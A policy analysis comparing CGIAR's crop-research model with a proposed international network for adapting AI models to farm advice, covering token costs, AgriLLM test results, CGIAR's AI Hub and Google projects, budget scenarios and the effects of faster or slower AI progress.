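| The output stays useful for years | Usually, although insects overcame the rice IR26 within three seasons | Local data and test questions do, but models seldom do |
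| Donors can afford the research | Yes, at about $1 billion a year for all of CGIAR | Yes for adapting models, no for building the best ones |
| Public institutes lead the science | Yes for tropical rice in the 1960s | No, private companies do |
| Field trials can check the results | Yes, by weighing the harvest | Yes, but people respond to advice in different ways, and the model may be out of date before the trial ends |

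### Where the comparison is weakest

Unlike a crop centre, an AI network would have to pay each time someone used what it gave away, and the best open-weight models are enormous. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Even at half a byte each, the parameters would fill 1.4 terabytes, more than the combined memory of two servers with eight 80-gigabyte chips each, so a farmers' cooperative that downloaded the model could not run it.

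Simple questions need much less. Suppose a farmer's question takes 3,500 tokens of input, mostly guidance that the app looks up, and 500 tokens of output. The programmer Simon Willison lists November 2026 prices for many models in *99 posts tagged “llm-pricing”*. The cheapest from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta cost $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, so this question would cost 0.06 cents. It would cost 1.2 cents with a mid-priced model such as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, and 4.8 cents with the company's best model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

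Models also go out of date much faster than crops. The cotton variety Sicot 53 was still worth registering in Brazil four years after it appeared in Australia, but few people would choose a four-year-old AI model today. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by only four months on average since January 2026. A network that spent two years perfecting its own model could find a better one available free by the time it finished. A good collection of Hausa speech stays useful longer because developers can use it to train new models as they come out.

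The third large difference is who controls the frontier. In the 1960s, IRRI's donors funded some of the best tropical rice breeding in the world, and IRRI could give the results to anyone. According to Epoch AI's index of AI ability, American developers have built every frontier model since 2023. Crop centres do not always lead their field now, either. Fowler and Coffey write in *Driving Strategic Investments in International Agricultural Research* that many centres have lost standing as other institutes bought better technology and hired the best scientists.

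Private control of frontier AI limits what a network could change. Moving the leading rice breeders to the Philippines changed which pests they worked on, but a network that adapts models would not move frontier research. Its engineers would adapt companies' models as national programmes adapted IRRI's breeding lines, and the companies would still decide which languages to train on, how to split words into tokens and what to charge.

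Field trials carry over to AI better, although advice is harder to test than seed. *Harnessing ICT to Increase Agricultural Production* (Casaburi, Kremer and Mullainathan, 2019) reports that text messages with farming advice raised Kenyan farmers' yields by 11.5 percent in one trial, but the same messages had no significant effect in a second. A network would therefore need to repeat its trials. The closest equivalent to the old international wheat trials is a consortium of companies, charities and universities that builds shared tests for AI farming advice (Center for Digital Agriculture, University of Illinois, 2026). Such tests can show whether an answer is correct, but not whether a farmer can afford to follow it.

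### CGIAR's own AI projects

CGIAR already does some of what an AI network would do. In December 2025 it launched an AI Hub in Abu Dhabi to turn its research and data into software. According to CGIAR's *Partnerships Powering AI Advances in Agriculture* (2025), the Hub grew out of a $200 million partnership between the United Arab Emirates and the Gates Foundation that also led to three other initiatives. The Abu Dhabi company ai71 and a local university, MBZUAI, supply much of the AI expertise.

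Most of the Hub's products do not exist yet. CGIAR lists a tool for searching its genebanks' 700,000 samples and another for managing water as "in development", and tools for farm policy and livestock as concepts. In a brief for funders, *AI for food systems transformation*, Jones-Garcia, Martins and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that some CGIAR centres are much better prepared to use AI than others. They blame incentives and working habits more than technology.

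The exception is AgriLLM, a free model for farming advice that ai71 released in December 2025. The UAE's Presidential Court is the main sponsor, and more than 15 organisations, including CGIAR, the World Bank and Kenya's national programme, contributed data or expertise. But ai71 retrained other companies' models instead of building its own. One version is based on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and another on Meta's Llama, as ai71's technology chief explains in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Grow a More Resilient Food Future*.

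ai71 reports on its model card that it retrained the Qwen version on about 200,000 examples, using eight chips for 38 hours. That would cost $760 at an assumed $2.50 per chip-hour. Finding, writing and checking the examples was the expensive part, but anyone can now use them to retrain a newer model.

To test AgriLLM, ai71 asked it 800 farming questions and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, compare the answers with reference answers. The table shows the results for the Qwen version and for GPT-4o itself, with and without a set of farming documents to consult.

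| Model | Overall correctness (0 to 1) | Share of its statements that matched the reference | Share of the reference facts it included |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.40 | 24% | 50% |
| AgriLLM | 0.49 | 39% | 35% |
| GPT-4o with documents | 0.49 | 35% | 63% |
| AgriLLM with documents | 0.56 | 51% | 50% |

AgriLLM made fewer unsupported statements but left out more information. For a farmer about to spray a field, a missing warning can matter as much as a false claim. GPT-4o with access to documents scored as well overall as AgriLLM without them, so a network might get much of the benefit by building a good document library and connecting it to an ordinary model. The test compares AgriLLM with a model that was already old, and nobody has used the test to measure harvests.

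CGIAR's project with Google aims to help breeders rather than advise farmers. Breeders usually walk through their plots and judge each plant by eye. CGIAR and Google Research are developing a model that would measure plants from drone and phone images, using data from more than 150 field stations (CGIAR, 2026). Google's philanthropic arm, Google.org, supports the work. CGIAR did not give the amount when it announced the project, but Rabil (2026) reports in *Crop Trust Leverages Google.org Support for Digital Innovation in Food Security* that the same Google.org programme gave $2 million to the Crop Trust, which supports genebanks.

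This project has not had time to affect farmers. In *Why crop breeding is entering an era of collaboration with AI*, Koo expects breeders to have such tools soon, but says releasing a new variety can take more than a decade. AI should speed up the measuring, but the plants still need time to grow. CGIAR tested Google-linked robots in its plots around 2022. Koo acknowledges that some technologies CGIAR has tried were too expensive or hard to adapt.

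In all three projects, CGIAR provides data, field stations and experts, while others supply the AI and most of the money for it. The sponsors chose to fund these projects, so the problems of earmarked funding apply here too.

Five other farm-advice services in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar provide better evidence about users. The Gates Foundation funded all five, and IRRI and CIMMYT led one of them. In *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers*, Collis, Kinyua and colleagues (2026) report on a survey of more than 800 users, who were more willing to recommend the services than users of other digital farm services were. But 30 percent had a university degree or similar qualification, so the respondents were not typical farmers. Half of those who had not followed the advice said they lacked the money or could not get the supplies.

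The five teams also found that much local work remains. In Hindi, one speech recognition system transcribed "mushroom" as "mosquitoes", and leading translation systems sometimes translated "paddy" as "money". The teams struggled to offer any service in Gikuyu in Kenya or Bhojpuri in Bihar. Each team had to find farming manuals, get permission to use them and have experts check them. The teams often repeated one another's work, which a network could do once for everyone.

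None of these projects has yet reported a measured effect on yields or incomes. IFPRI, CGIAR's food policy institute, is leading a trial of one of the five services, Farmer.Chat, in 600 Kenyan villages. Researchers installed the app for farmers in half of the villages, chosen at random, and will compare their knowledge, farming practices, harvests and incomes with those of farmers in the other half. The trial runs until March 2027 (Abate, 2025, *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI*). A second trial, in 317 Ethiopian villages, is due to end in December 2027. CGIAR's ability to run studies of this size may be more useful to an AI network than its ability to make models.

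### What $1 billion a year could buy

The table shows one way an AI network could spend $1 billion a year from donors, roughly CGIAR's budget in 2024. The token prices are real prices from late 2026. Everything else, including how the money is divided, is an assumption.

| Item | Yearly budget | Assumed costs | What it buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | $240 million | 1.2 cents a question, at real prices of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens | 20 billion questions, or 200 each for 100 million people |
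| Adapting open-weight models | $100 million | $150,000 per engineer; $2.50 per chip-hour | 500 engineers and 10 million chip-hours |
| Local data | $300 million | $10 million per speech collection; $2 million per set of checked national guidelines and records | 20 speech collections and 50 sets of guidelines |
| Regional testing centres | $260 million | $10 million per centre; $4 million per large field trial | 10 centres and 40 trials |
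| Management, security and reserves | $100 million | 10 percent of the budget | Staff, audits and a cushion against donor cuts |

The choice of model affects the budget more than any other price. On the cheapest models, the 20 billion questions would cost $12 million, leaving $228 million of the $240 million for other things. On GPT-6.2 Astra or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, they would cost $960 million, almost the entire budget. A sensible network would send most questions to a cheap model and pass only the hard ones to a more expensive one. If the mid-priced model wrote another 1,500 tokens of reasoning before each answer, a question would cost 2.7 cents, and the $240 million would cover about 9 billion questions instead of 20 billion.

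The network would have enough chips to adapt models. Ten million chip-hours a year would cover nearly 33,000 retraining runs the size of AgriLLM's, far more than 500 engineers could prepare or check. Even if larger models needed a hundred times as much computing, the chips would still cover about 330 runs a year.

The figure of 100 million users is very optimistic. Digital Green's AI chatbot, Farmer.Chat, had reached 460,000 farmers when the World Bank published *Can AI give small scale producers the right advice?* The Bank adds that in many African countries fewer than 10 percent of farmers use any digital farm technology. The budget also leaves out phones, electricity and local staff, which governments or users would have to pay for.

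An AI service would have to help farmers considerably more than simpler technology, such as recorded phone messages, to justify its higher price. The government of Odisha, in eastern India, sends farmers weekly recorded advice by phone and runs an automated hotline. Devex's *Customized digital advice can help farmers adapt and thrive* puts the cost at 15 cents per farmer a year, for nearly 7 million farmers. The network would spend $2.40 per user on hosted access alone, or 12 cents with the cheapest models.

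By comparison, Anthropic, a frontier AI company, spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. At that rate, the network's yearly budget would last nine days. Anthropic's spending covers serving customers as well as research.

The final training run is a small part of the cost of developing a model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Only about $500 million of that went on the final training runs of models it released, and the rest went on experiments, data and other research. A network with $1 billion could pay for a final training run, but it would have little left for the research needed to decide what to train, or to operate the model for 100 million people.

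### A network, a cash fund or a joint frontier model

Instead of running a network, donors could give the same $1 billion a year to governments to spend on AI or anything else. Or several states could put it toward a frontier model of their own.

| Test | Adaptation network | Cash fund | Joint frontier project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local fit | Strong where it has good data and trials | Depends on what each government buys | Potentially strong, since members control training from the start |
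| Reach | Large if people already have phones and power | Can include people without them | Small, because training uses up the money |
| Independence | Members keep the data and tests but rely on others for new models | Governments choose what to buy but still rely on donors and foreign suppliers | High if the model is good enough, though members still need foreign chips |
| Safety | Adds little to what is already public, and tests for harm | Usually adds little danger, but nobody has to test for harm | Creates a powerful new model that members must protect |

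The network does best at fitting AI to local conditions, because countries share the cost of data and trials. If a $1 billion cash fund were split equally among the UN's 92 vulnerable states, each would get about $11 million, which would barely pay for one collection of speech data. Governments could pool their shares to avoid this, but then they would be setting up a network of their own.

A cash fund has wider reach. A government could use its share to connect schools to the internet or help farmers buy the supplies that half of the non-followers in Kenya and Bihar said they could not get or afford. It could also choose to spend the money on something else.

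The network would be more independent than it seems, because it could switch to an open-weight model if it lost access to its hosted one, as Anthropic's customers did for nearly three weeks in June 2026. In October Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro at the same price as OpenAI's mid-priced model and promised to publish its weights within weeks. Willison notes that it scored close to the best American models on an independent index. But the network would still depend on companies like Moonshot continuing to publish their models' weights.

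A joint frontier project would remove that dependence only if it succeeded. Its members could choose the languages and the tokenizer from the start, which an adaptation network cannot do. Repeating a frontier result is also cheaper than achieving it first, and Epoch AI argues that a competitor who learns what works could do so for a fraction of the original cost. However, Chinese companies already do something close to this and let others download the resulting models, so the members would be paying mainly for control, which matters more in defence than in a clinic in Chad.

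The network would also be safer than a joint frontier project, provided that it tests the models it adapts and avoids weakening their safeguards. Protections on hosted models can hinder legitimate work. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains that the model passes many questions about biology and hacking to less capable models, so a plant scientist studying a crop disease might get a weaker answer until Anthropic approved them for wider access. A network could apply for this access on behalf of its members' laboratories, which would otherwise each have to apply separately.

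### If progress slows or speeds up

The joint frontier project would gain most from slower progress. If it took three years to match today's best model, and the top score on Epoch AI's index kept rising by about 14 points a year, the project would finish 42 points behind. The gap would be 21 points if the pace of progress halved and 84 if it doubled. OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are about 8 points apart on the index. Slower progress could therefore give the project's members real independence instead of an expensive, outdated model.

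Slower AI progress would also help the network, since its adapted models would last longer and its trials would finish before the models they tested became obsolete. The Kenyan trial of Farmer.Chat takes 19 months, long enough for several generations of models to appear.

The network's biggest risk from faster AI progress is losing its lead in adapting AI to local languages and conditions. If companies closed the remaining language gaps within a year or two, as Anthropic nearly did for exam questions in Yoruba, much of the $300 million for local data would be wasted. Governments might then do better to spend the money on phones and electricity. The network would still be useful for providing current prices and national rules and for running trials, because a more capable model would lack recent local information, such as whether a district's only seed dealer has closed.

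Faster progress would also make open-weight models more dangerous. They trail closed models by six to seven months in hacking ability, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The same page reports that the Chinese model GLM 5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for about $1,000 each. If the pace of progress doubled, open-weight models would be much more capable even with a six-month lag, and developers or governments might stop the release of the strongest ones. The network would then have to choose between older open-weight models and hosted access on a provider's terms.
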